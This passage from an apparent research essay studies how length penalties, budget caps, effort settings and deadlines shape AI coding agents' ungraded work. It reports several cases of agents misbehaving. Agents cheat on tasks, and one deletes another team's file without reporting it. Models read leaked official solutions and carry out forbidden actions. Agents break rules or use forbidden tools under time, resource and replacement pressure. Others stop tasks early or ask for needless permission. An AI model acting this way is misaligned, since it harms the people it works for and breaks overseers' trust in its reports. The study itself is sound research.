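where $|o|$ is the number of tokens in the response and $\gamma$ is a small positive number. Every extra token in a correct response lowers the reward by $\gamma$, which is a cost of effort in the economists' sense. The model doesn't have to find the work unpleasant.

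Suppose $\gamma$ is one millionth, and the shop's agent can pass the tests with 40,000 tokens, or with 50,000 if it also writes the documentation. The reward is 0.96 without documentation and 0.95 with it. This difference is tiny compared with that between passing and failing. But if the bug is easy and all eight practice attempts pass, their rewards differ only because of length, so training favours the attempts without documentation.

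Some penalties make small differences matter more. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) penalises a correct answer in proportion to

$$\frac{|o_i|-\text{mean}}{\text{std}},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the correct answers to the same question. If four of the shop's attempts take 40,000 tokens and four take 50,000, each of the longer ones is one standard deviation above the mean. The same would be true if they were only 100 tokens longer. A one-line entry in a change log could then attract as large a penalty as a full page of documentation. In practice, attempts differ in length for many other reasons, and this would usually drown out the effect of one short line.

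Experiments with length penalties have had mixed results. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that predicts search queries. The model may give a short answer because the user's intention is obvious or because it has guessed a popular query without using the input, and a plain length penalty treats both cases the same. During training, a fixed penalty first led the model to answer directly with little visible reasoning. As the penalty continued, the reasoning disappeared faster than the model could learn to keep its answers based on the input. *Think Dense, Not Long* also reports that simple penalties often worsen performance, and *APR* (2026) attributes this risk to penalties that don't distinguish redundant steps from necessary ones.

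A length penalty can also help. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) describes a reward that subtracted up to half a point for length and gave nothing for answers cut off at the limit. With this reward, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, became more accurate and more efficient on a yes-or-no task about stories. The researchers suspect that the penalty would be harder to balance in long-form writing. Documentation and final reports are closer to long-form writing than to a yes-or-no question.

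A length limit during training can discourage ungraded work even if token use itself is not penalized. *Towards Flash Thinking* gives any response over the maximum length an accuracy score of −1, lower than the score for a wrong answer. Suppose the shop's agent trained under this rule and earned 1 for passing. If writing documentation raised the risk of hitting the limit from 1% to 3%, it would lower the expected reward of an otherwise successful attempt by 0.04, because 2% of attempts would score −1 instead of 1. The agent might learn to finish early and keep doing so in jobs with no limit.

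If the grader deducted enough for missing documentation, neither a length penalty nor a cut-off would favour leaving it out. NIST warns that developers must design training tasks carefully, or models can settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Leaving something out is the easiest of these solutions, since the agent doesn't have to find a bug in the grader. A grader that covers more of the work may still have gaps. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) ranks solutions that pass the tests on five further aspects of quality, but documentation isn't one of them. One of the five is minimality, which rewards agents for changing only what is necessary.

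Training can also encourage longer output. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a model trained without a length penalty wrote longer and longer answers, while its reasoning stayed about the same length. The researchers interpret this as the model exploiting a reward that favoured long responses. An agent trained this way would be more likely to write too much documentation than too little. Whether training penalises or rewards extra effort therefore depends on the developer's choices.

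Most of these experiments trained models to answer single questions and measured the accuracy and length of their answers. To test directly how a length penalty affects neglect, researchers could train two copies of an agent, one with the penalty and one without, on jobs that include an ungraded part. They could then give both copies new jobs with plenty of tokens and compare how often each did the ungraded part.

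### How much models differ

If training largely determines how agents treat a check, models from different developers should behave differently, and they do differ in how often they cheat. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, 62.8%.

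Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary that it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting this.

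These are mostly things an agent does rather than things it leaves undone, so an agent that fixed the checkout bug honestly but ignored the documentation would probably count as clean. A low rate is therefore an encouraging sign of how a model treats checks in general, but it can't show that the model takes care over ungraded work.

The individual rates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank means little. But the difference between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be noise. Rates also differ a lot between models from the same company. Faisal reports 14.1% for Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, and between 8.0% and 19.5% for Google's Gemini 4 models, compared with 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

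This spread is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents inevitably game their checks to a serious degree. It doesn't contradict Wang and Huang's theorem, which puts no lower bound on the amount of neglect. The theorem would hold even if $\lambda$, the pull of evaluation on the agent, were close to zero for one model and close to 1 for another. But a principal cares about the amount, and if neglect varies between models even half as much as cheating does, the choice of model could matter more to the shop than the choice of check.

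A low rate on one set of tasks may not carry over to another. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in cybersecurity evaluations, counting any action that went outside the permitted scope or broke an explicit rule. It found cheating in every model it tested, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions but carried them out anyway. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads the agents' reasoning and actions can miss cases. Developers can evidently make cheating rare on ordinary tasks, but some of it may well be hard to eliminate, especially on difficult tasks with strict rules.

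## What happens when the budget is cut

Most of the agents in the code-review and cheating studies weren't short of tokens, so those studies can't show what a shortage adds. Measuring that requires cutting the budget and comparing the results. Nabi and colleagues did this with enforced caps. Other researchers have varied the effort setting or the length of a model's reasoning, and Claude Code users had an unplanned trial of a lower default in the spring of 2026.

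### An enforced cap and an unrelated sentence

Nabi and colleagues had agents repair small Python programs in 5,835 runs with two open models. In each round, the model returned a complete corrected program, and the software ran hidden tests on it and reported only how many passed. The model could then try again, for up to ten rounds. In the main experiment, Qwen3-Coder-30B tried to repair each of 136 programs four times under each of five conditions.

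The researchers based the caps on the number of tokens a single attempt used. A tight cap allowed roughly one attempt, a medium cap two and a generous cap four. The table gives the results for the medium cap of 1,532 tokens, with 544 runs in each row.

| Condition | Programs solved | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved program | Runs that the cap ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap, no added sentence | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 | – |
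| No cap, but a sentence states one | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 | – |
| Silent cap | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 | 253 |
| Cap and an unrelated sentence | 60.7% | 602 | 992 | 214 |
| Cap and a sentence that states it | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 | 229 |

The silent cap lowered the share of programs solved by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 25.0) and cut the tokens used per solved program to about a twelfth. Much of that saving came from runs that were making no progress. A quarter of the runs in the first row hit a safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens that the model couldn't see. Under the ceiling's rules, each of these runs must have used at least 23,000 tokens, so together they used more than half of the uncapped agent's tokens.

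The unrelated sentence works like the placebo in a drug trial, showing how much adding any sentence changes the result. Announcing the cap raised the share solved by 4.4 points over the silent cap, but the unrelated sentence raised it by 7.2 points. The announcement did 2.8 points worse than the unrelated sentence, which could be chance (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7). The interval rules out a difference of 10 points, the size the researchers had decided in advance would matter in practice.

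Nabi and colleagues think adding a sentence on any topic may change what the model writes. But they tested only one unrelated sentence, and it mentioned evaluation, which may have had its own effect.

With the tight cap, the model scored 4.2 points lower when told about the cap than when given the unrelated sentence. That difference is barely statistically significant, and only without correcting for the number of comparisons. Other ways of telling the model didn't help either. In smaller groups of runs, it did about as well with a countdown in every round as with a neutral line (58.0% against 58.7%). Adding advice to plan, or a warning that the attempt would end at the cap, worked no better than the plain announcement. The size of the cap mattered much more. On a separate set of 18 programs, the model solved 63.0% with the tight cap, 70.8% with the medium one and 82.4% with the generous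 one.

The last column of the table shows that every failure in the capped runs was a cut-off. With a silent cap, the model left 253 of 544 runs (46.5%) unsolved, the same number that the cap ended. The numbers also match in the other two capped conditions. The model used almost the same number of tokens per run whether it was told the cap (609) or not (602), so there is no sign that it planned around the limit.

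These results may not carry over to the agents that organisations use. Each repair involved a single function, and the models were small. The second model, Qwen3-4B, succeeded in 11.1% of its runs without a cap and in none with a cap. The researchers had planned to test a leading model on whole code repositories but lacked the money. A cap of 1,532 tokens also leaves very few tokens for planning. Bai and colleagues found that two models used, on average, over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same real software issues.

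More importantly, the model had to write only a program, with no documentation, report or tests of its own, so the experiment couldn't have detected a shift away from unmeasured work.

### Less thinking on legal work and code

Lowering the effort setting differs from setting a budget, and it doesn't always save money. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared effort settings for eight models on four benchmarks. On tasks it could solve at every setting, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning switched off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much. But the setting is an easy way to make an agent do less, and researchers have studied it far more than budget caps.

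More effort doesn't reliably give better work. In *Parthenon Law*, Geng and Liu (2026) tested agents on legal matters. The agents read a set of documents and wrote something like a memo, which a grader checked against a long list of criteria. Geng and Liu varied the effort on ten of the hardest matters, which had 545 criteria between them. GPT-5.5 did better at high effort than at medium or the top setting, so cutting its effort from the top setting to high would have improved its work on average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better at medium than at low or high, and slightly better still at its top setting. On a few matters, accuracy at the top setting was less than half of what it was at medium, because the agent used the extra reasoning to build on a wrong approach.

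The comparison uses overall accuracy, so it doesn't show whether lower effort affects some kinds of criteria more than others. Overall accuracy can also be high when few matters meet every criterion. At medium effort on the full set of 1,251 matters, Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 82.8% of the criteria, but it met all of them on only 11.8% of matters.

Reasoning can also be partly redundant. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, tested Qwen3-32B, a small open model, with and without reasoning on three sets of Python tasks. Reasoning raised the share solved from 71.1% to 76.5% on one set of coding problems and from 3.5% to 7.9% on real bugs. It made no significant difference on another set of coding problems, although the model typically wrote more than 2,000 tokens of reasoning per task. The researchers then had Qwen3-32B write solutions from only the first half of stored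 reasoning from four models, and correctness didn't fall significantly. In one example, the complete function appeared in the reasoning 211 tokens before the end, and the model used the remaining tokens to check it.

So a moderate cut might mostly remove repetition. Bai and colleagues' results also suggest this. They ranked four runs on the same issue by cost and found that accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. The most expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. However, Bai and colleagues didn't assign those costs, and an agent that is struggling will spend more. Huang and colleagues controlled the length, but they recorded only correctness, and they chose where to cut. An agent that has to save tokens itself could drop something else.

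### Effects on different kinds of quality

*From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) reports separate results for three kinds of work on the same 83 bugs: finding the faulty lines, repairing them, and writing a test that fails on the faulty code and passes on the repaired code. The table shows GPT-5.6 Sol's results at three effort settings, averaged over three agents that used it. Each figure comes from 249 runs.

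| Effort | Bugs repaired | Working tests written | Score for locating faulty lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 59.0% | 63.5% | 33.7% |
| Medium | 65.9% | 64.3% | 32.3% |
| High | 67.1% | 70.3% | 31.9% |

Cutting effort from high to medium lowers scores by 6.0 points on tests and only 1.2 on repairs. Cutting it further to low lowers them by 6.9 points on repairs and 0.8 on tests. If the online shop's agent behaved like this, its own tests would get worse first and its repairs later, while it would locate faults slightly better at each step down. The part of the work that declined most would depend on the effort level the shop started from. However, the six-point loss on tests is only 15 runs out of 249, and the agents did each kind of work as a separate, graded task, so they never had to choose between them.

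*Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026) describes an experiment in which the total score hid most of the effect of effort. Agents built the same web application 90 times, and a person checked 14 features of each result. A feature earned three points if it worked immediately and two if the agent fixed it after one message describing the fault. The leading models averaged about 41 points out of 42 whatever the setting. But Claude Opus 4.7 got everything right at the first attempt in 16 of 18 runs at the higher of two effort settings and in only 5 of 18 at the lower one. The higher setting cost 9 to 29% more. A principal who saw only the total score would have thought the lower setting better value, and would have overlooked the time a person spent finding and reporting faults.

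Documentation, one of the 14 features, failed at the first attempt in 2 of the 90 runs. Agents evidently tend to write documentation when a detailed specification asks for it.

Mehta scored the application's appearance separately, and a request for polished design raised that score from 3.0 to 4.5 out of 5. In six runs at the higher effort setting with a one-paragraph version of this request, only one application worked perfectly at the first attempt. Effort may have shifted from reliability to appearance, but the 18 runs with the much better record include six with a longer design request. With an older model, the short request was also associated with more perfect runs (3 of 6, compared with 1 of 20). The runs were few and not randomly assigned, so the contrast is at most a reason to investigate further.

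#### Security and maintainability

Sonar, which sells code-scanning software, tested GPT-5, now an old model, at four levels of reasoning on more than 4,400 Java tasks. According to Security Boulevard's *How reasoning impacts LLM coding models* (2025), the model passed 80.5% of the tasks at the low level and 81.8% at the high one. The scanner flagged 13,887 issues in the code at the low level, 30% fewer than the 19,968 at the high one. The model also wrote more code when it reasoned more, which gave the scanner more to flag.

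However, GPT-5 was much better at avoiding common, serious security vulnerabilities at the medium and high levels than at lower ones. If the shop had graded only whether the code passed its tests, a cut from high to low would have harmed security while improving another unmeasured quality.

Even the improvement is doubtful, because a scanner's count poorly predicts how easily people or agents can work with the code later. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) measured this more directly, using pairs of tasks where the second task builds on code from the first. Agents' code made later work harder in ways that the usual automatic maintainability measures generally didn't explain.

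Effort also has uneven effects on finding security flaws. In *SWE-Test* (2026), the model GLM-5.1 had to find inputs that expose vulnerabilities. With feedback on its attempts, it succeeded in 15, 17 and 23 of 60 trials at low, medium and high effort. Without feedback, it succeeded in 4, 2 and 11. The difference between 4 and 2 means little, but in both cases most of the gain came between medium and high effort.

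#### Facts, citations and confidence

*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined research reports by 14 models and checked whether the citations' links worked, whether the pages were relevant, and whether they supported the claims. When agents searched more, the links still worked and the pages were still relevant, but the citations became less factually accurate. A tighter limit on searching might therefore have improved accuracy, which a grader that only followed links would not have measured.

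*S1Arena-MM* (2026) compared 13 open models with and without reasoning on questions about images. Reasoning made all of them more accurate, but it also raised the Brier score of ten. The Brier score measures the gap between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, so higher is normally worse. Switching off reasoning would make those ten models less accurate but their stated confidence more trustworthy.

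Cutting the reasoning budget can change how agents fail as well as how often. In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of agents handled a simulated bomb and succeeded in 59.7% of games with unlimited reasoning, 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 20.4% with no reasoning. Fewer teams ran out of time with capped reasoning than with none (41 compared with 75), but more took a wrong action (109 compared with 97). *DeepTool* (2026) reports that a very small reasoning budget can be worse than none on hard tasks, because the reasoning becomes shallow or stops halfway.

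#### Self-checking and shortcuts

Sun and colleagues counted the places in agents' steps where the agent planned a check, ran one or compared a result with what it expected. On command-line tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort, it averaged 12.3 of these at the highest setting and 6.6 at the lowest. Nearly half of the checking disappeared, but the test results stayed the same. On software issues, all eight models checked less at their lowest setting.

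A principal who sees only passes and failures can't see that loss. It may also be harmless, since the work passed anyway. An agent can also check the wrong thing. On one task that involved cleaning up a code repository, GLM-5.2 checked more at its highest effort, but it also rewrote the repository's history and removed something the task required it to keep. The run at lower effort passed.

In this study, GPT-5.6 Sol took a shortcut more often when it was set to a higher effort level. The software tasks came with a history of the code in which an agent could find the official solution. The model read that solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at the second-highest level that OpenAI offers. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at the higher level fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Looking for an existing answer also takes effort,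 and an agent with a larger budget may be better at finding ways around the work that the test was supposed to measure.

Sun and colleagues also found that every model failed some tasks at higher effort that it had solved at lower effort. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort but 73 at the next level up. But they ran each agentic task only once per setting, and in a smaller study with repeated runs, such reversals were about as common as expected by chance.

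Tests sometimes show no difference between low and high effort. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) tried five effort levels on two programming tasks, and the agent got full marks every time, though on one task the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest. The paper rightly doesn't conclude that effort is useless, because a score that is already at its maximum can't rise. The score also wouldn't show a loss in anything the tests leave out.

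### A lower default in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes two cuts that passed the company's tests but that users or wider tests later detected. On 4 March, the company lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and it used up customers' allowances quickly. In internal tests, medium effort did slightly worse on most tasks but was much faster.

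Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change. Anthropic doesn't say in its account whether its internal tests had missed part of the loss or users minded a small loss more than it expected.

The second cut was a word limit, which Anthropic added to the instructions on 16 April. It allowed at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in the final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. After the complaints, the company ran broader tests with individual lines of the instructions removed. One test showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit on 20 April. The limit applied to what an agent wrote about its work, but the 3% drop was in a test score and doesn't show whether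 the reports became less informative.

A third problem overlapped with these but was unrelated to a budget. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug deleted Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for more than an hour. Claude kept working without access to the reasons for its earlier choices. The deletion was supposed to happen only once, to make resuming the session faster and cheaper. The bug probably also made users' allowances run out faster, because the software had to reprocess text it would otherwise have stored. Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints had a real basis and that the faults were in the software around the models.

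#### What one user's logs showed

The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, who analysed logs of her own team's use. Claw Times, a news site, reports that the logs covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls. The average number of times Claude read code before an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. A script that caught Claude stopping early, avoiding responsibility or asking for needless permission had never been triggered before 8 March. It was then triggered about ten times a day until the end of the month.

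A test of the finished code could miss this sort of change, at least on easy tasks. But the timing only partly fits a lower default. In *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026), Laurenzo says the agent shifted from researching first to editing first between late February and early March, so the shift seems to have begun before 4 March. Anthropic had already made another change in early February, which let the model adjust how much it reasoned. Nolan also quotes a research manager at Microsoft who found the agent sloppy even with the effort set to maximum. A lower default can't explain that, though the deletion bug might.

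Laurenzo had linked the change in behaviour to a fall in the depth of Claude's reasoning. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, disputed this part of her analysis. Posting as bcherny, he replied that a February update had hidden the reasoning from users' screens without reducing it. If so, logs from that period wouldn't reliably show how much Claude was thinking. Cherny didn't explain in that reply why Claude read less code before editing.

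The supplier, Anthropic, made this cut. Claude didn't decide to economise, and most customers didn't choose medium effort, although Anthropic announced the change in the program and let Claude Code users reverse it. A supplier that charges subscribers a flat fee is in a similar position to Hart and colleagues' contractor, because it saves money when each task uses fewer tokens. The motive makes no difference to the quality customers receive, but it was disputed. Some users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power. The company denied that it degrades its models to cope with demand and said it had acted on complaints about waiting times and token use.

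The episode is weak evidence about how agents divide a limited budget. Several changes overlapped, users weren't randomly assigned to settings, and nobody compared measured and unmeasured quality on the same tasks. It does show that a cut can pass a developer's tests for weeks and still do harm that a broader set of tests detects.

### Whether agents can forecast what they will spend

To divide a small budget sensibly, an agent needs some idea of how much of it the remaining work will take. Bai and colleagues found that agents forecast this poorly before a task. An agent might still forecast better once it has started work and seen the code.

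In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models on four kinds of task: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that require searching, software issues, and managing a simulated warehouse. They first let the agent work without a budget and recorded what it used. They then replayed the run up to each step and asked the same model how much more it would need. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible. Asking in a replay kept the resources used for forecasting separate from those used for the work.

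For a run that succeeds, the score for a range from $L$ to $H$ is

$$S = \mathbf{1}[L \le R \le H]\cdot\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{H-L}{R}\right),$$

where $R$ is the amount the agent really went on to use. The first factor is 1 if the range contains $R$ and 0 if it doesn't, and the second rewards narrow ranges. If the agent needs 20,000 more tokens, a forecast of 15,000 to 25,000 scores 0.5, while a forecast of 10,000 to 18,000 scores nothing.

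On software issues, GPT-5.2 Instant was the best forecaster, but its ranges contained the true figure only 44% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most issues, but its ranges contained it 30% of the time. Across all the tasks, skill at the work correlated only weakly with skill at forecasting (about 0.35). Every model's forecasts were too low more often than too high on every kind of task.

The models were also slow to recognise that a run would fail. In runs that did fail, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Even so, stopping a run as soon as the model declared the task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

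Training helped with some of this. A small Qwen model's accuracy in judging whether it could finish the puzzle rose from 25.5% to about 90%. Its ranges improved less, and after the full training they contained the true figure 47% of the time. On software issues, the trained model produced no ranges that Lin and colleagues could score. Models trained on one task also kept only 17 to 36% of their score when they moved to a different one.

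An agent that underestimates how many tokens a task will take can appear to neglect other work. Suppose the shop's agent has 60,000 tokens. It expects the repair to take 30,000 and the documentation 10,000, so it starts with the repair and sees no need to economise. If the repair takes 55,000, only 5,000 are left for the documentation. Researchers who find poor documentation after a budget cut would therefore need to rule out a bad forecast before blaming the lack of a grade.

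## What happens when the agent believes it is running out

The online shop's agent would skip the documentation to save tokens only if it believed it was running out, and that belief could be wrong. Some agents have cut back when they weren't near their limit, and others have ignored a limit they were about to hit.

### A context window that seemed full

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, Cognition rebuilt its coding agent, Devin, around it. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes the model as the first the company had seen that was aware of its own context window. As the window filled, the model summarised its progress and settled on fixes more quickly. It also took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it believed the window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left, which Cognition called "context anxiety". The model consistently underestimated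 how many tokens remained, though its estimates were very precise.

Cognition first tried to override the behaviour with instructions. A prompt at the start of the conversation wasn't enough, so the engineers put reminders at both the beginning and the end. Raising the model's apparent token limit also worked well. When Cognition switched on a test version with a million-token context window but capped usage at 200,000 tokens, the model behaved normally.

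That fix comes close to testing the effect of belief alone, because it led the model to believe it had a larger window without letting it use the extra space. But Cognition published no counts of shortcuts or unfinished tasks before and after the change. It also didn't list what the model skipped, so it's unclear from this episode whether the model protected the work that a test would measure.

Near the end of its context window, the model wrote more notes and summaries, both for the user and for its own later use. It sometimes spent more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem. This doesn't fit the worry about unmeasured work, because tests of the finished code wouldn't measure the notes. When the model believed it was running out of room, it did more of one kind of ungraded work, and the task itself suffered. Cognition suspects that training had taught the model to store its progress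 in files. The notes weren't very good, though, and sometimes left out important details of the task.

Anthropic saw the same behaviour in its own long-running agents. Replacing earlier history with a summary didn't stop it, so the engineers had the agent start again with an empty context window and a handover file. When Anthropic later ran the same software with Claude Opus 4.5, the agent no longer wrapped up early, and the restarts had become "dead weight". Stopping early was therefore a trait of a particular model, and agents that can see their context window don't necessarily do it. This doesn't show that Opus 4.5 divided its remaining tokens well.

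### Deadlines in turns and in seconds

Other agents hardly react to a limit. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents negotiated a job offer, one as the hiring manager and the other as the candidate. They bargained over issues such as salary, signing bonus and holidays. Each had a private table of what every option was worth to it, and some trades benefited both. They took turns until one accepted an offer, one walked away or the limit ended the talks.

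The pairs of agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to reach a deal. The software deducted time for each message at 150 words a minute, roughly the pace of speech, and the prompt explained this rule. Some pairs learned the total only at the start, while others also saw the remaining seconds at every turn. With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, 12 of 300 pairs reached a deal without the countdown and 97 of 300 did with it.

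The countdown barely changed the offers or the total number of words, but it made the agents more likely to accept. For offers of the same value and the same deadline, the odds of acceptance were more than six times higher with the countdown. Without it, time usually ran out while the agents were still bargaining over offers that were just as good.

Under a limit of five to nine turns, the same model reached a deal in 98 to 100% of negotiations. In the five negotiations that failed, one agent had deliberately walked away. Too few messages can't explain the failures under a time limit, because those pairs exchanged 6.7 messages on average, more than the five in which the model nearly always reached a deal.

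It may matter whether the limit is set in turns or seconds. An agent can count turns by looking at the conversation, but to track seconds it has to estimate the number of words so far and convert them at 150 a minute. An average negotiation of 627 words takes about 251 seconds, which is longer than the shortest deadline. The agents had all the information they needed for this calculation, but nothing prompted them to do it.

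In a follow-up, Sehgal and colleagues told agents to work out before each move how much time had passed and how much was left. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Deadline stated once | Countdown at every turn | Told to track the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 23.7% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 70.3% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 35.3% | 14.3% |

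Tracking the time helped one model more than a countdown did, helped another less, and didn't help the third, so arithmetic can't be the whole problem. In another test, GPT-5.1-chat-latest saw a message at every turn saying that the deadline was approaching and that it should act with urgency. It made more deals with this message than with the countdown, even though the message didn't include the time left. The model apparently had more trouble changing its strategy based on the number of seconds left than learning that number.

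Sehgal and colleagues don't treat turn limits and time limits as a matched comparison, because a turn limit also removes the penalty for long messages, which changes the best way to negotiate. The effect of the countdown also varied a lot between models. It made no difference to a small Qwen model with reasoning switched off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had reacted strongly to its context window, reached a deal in at most 3.7% of negotiations with or without the countdown, which is too few to show how it responds to a time limit.

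All of those models are old, but newer ones can be just as unresponsive. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, asked Claude models to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1, and the software rejected the sample if the answer came late. With a prompt that allowed 60 seconds, Claude Opus 5.5's answers were worth 0.454 points on average. Under a deadline of 2.1 seconds, most of those answers would have been late, and the rest would have earned only 0.047.

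Opus therefore had a lot to gain from answering faster. When Barazandeh and colleagues put the 2.1-second deadline in the prompt, the value Opus delivered rose by only 0.019 points (95% confidence interval −0.004 to 0.043), and it made the same decision as before 97% of the time. Claude Haiku 5.5 with reasoning made the same decision 85% of the time. Some of that difference is probably chance, because Haiku without reasoning changed 23 of 240 answers when the researchers repeated the same requests. The experiment used single decisions, so the models had no later steps they could cut to save time.

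Tokens are harder for an agent to track than turns but easier than seconds. An agent can't easily count its own tokens, but software can show it a running total. The difficulty of counting may partly explain why announcing the cap made no difference in Nabi and colleagues' repair experiment, although a countdown didn't help there either. If the unit does matter, a step limit should influence the agent's choices more than a time or money limit that the prompt mentions once, and an advisory budget with a countdown might too. For the shop, a tight limit that the agent ignores would mostly just cut runs short.

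### Rules that stand in the way of the goal

An agent may also recognise a shortage correctly and find that it can't finish the job within the rules. Jiang and Tang created such conflicts by adding strict rules to existing tests of travel planning, web use and tool use, along with a medical scenario. In one case, the agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without using a plane. It searched the trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and decided to book a flight as an exception. Without cues about urgency, the agent refused and explained that no permitted route existed.

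Jiang and Tang recorded the share of applicable rules that agents followed at each step and how often the agents reached the goal. The table compares the results under low and high pressure for the five models they tested.

| Model | Rules kept, low pressure | Rules kept, high pressure | Goals reached, low pressure | Goals reached, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
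| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |

Every model broke more rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents strategically trade safety for success. GPT-4o's results fit this, and Llama's fit it slightly, but the other three models also reached fewer goals under high pressure. The goal figures are hard to interpret because they count as successes both well-explained refusals of impossible tasks and runs that reached the goal by breaking a rule.

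The researchers also tried to separate the effect of perceived pressure from that of the task itself. They shielded the agent's planner from messages about urgency and failed attempts. If perceived pressure were the whole cause, the shielded planner should have followed about as many rules in the high-pressure tasks as in the others. Shielding reduced the drop in rule-following from 22.4 to 12.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 13.0 to 4.7 for Qwen3-32B, but only from 16.6 to 14.6 for GPT-4o. Jiang and Tang regard this as confirmation that perceived pressure causes the violations. However, most of GPT-4o's drop must have another cause, unless signs of pressure still reached the planner.

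Their definition of pressure includes shortages of time, steps and money, but also broken tools, rigid rules and emotional users. The main results combine all of these, so they don't show how much shortages contribute.

### Time and resource pressure measured separately

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested different kinds of pressure separately on 12 models. The agents worked on simulated tasks in four high-risk fields, including cybersecurity. Each task came with two tools that were supposed to achieve the same result. The instructions allowed one and explicitly forbade the other, warning of the harm it would do. The permitted tool always failed, and the error message said the agent hadn't caused the fault.

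An agent that hadn't used the forbidden tool then got up to 12 messages, each raising the pressure further. For time pressure, the deadline moved from more than six months away to less than an hour away. For resource pressure, the agent read that it was losing computing power, memory or remaining tool calls. The table gives the share of runs in which a model used the forbidden tool at any point.

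| Model | No pressure | Time pressure | Resource pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 12.6% | 11.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 15.9% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 44.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 80.2% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 81.8% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 68.6% | 70.6% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.4% | 48.2% |

Running out of time or resources wasn't an unusually effective kind of pressure. The other four kinds, which included financial losses and threats to replace the agent, averaged between 42.8% and 49.0%. Time and resources were the most effective kinds for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, the two models that used the forbidden tool least, but only by a few points.

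The gap between the pressured runs and the baseline overstates the effect of pressure. The baseline covers one round, while a pressured run could last 13. Each extra round gave the agent another opportunity to use the forbidden tool, and more evidence that the permitted one didn't work. Suppose o3 had a constant 2.2% chance of using the forbidden tool in every round, whatever the messages contained. After 13 rounds, the total would be

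$$1 - (1 - 0.022)^{13} \approx 25\%,$$

which is about twice the rate it actually reached under time pressure. The rounds aren't really independent, because some tasks tempt a model more than others. But the calculation shows that a large rise over the baseline can occur without any response to pressure.

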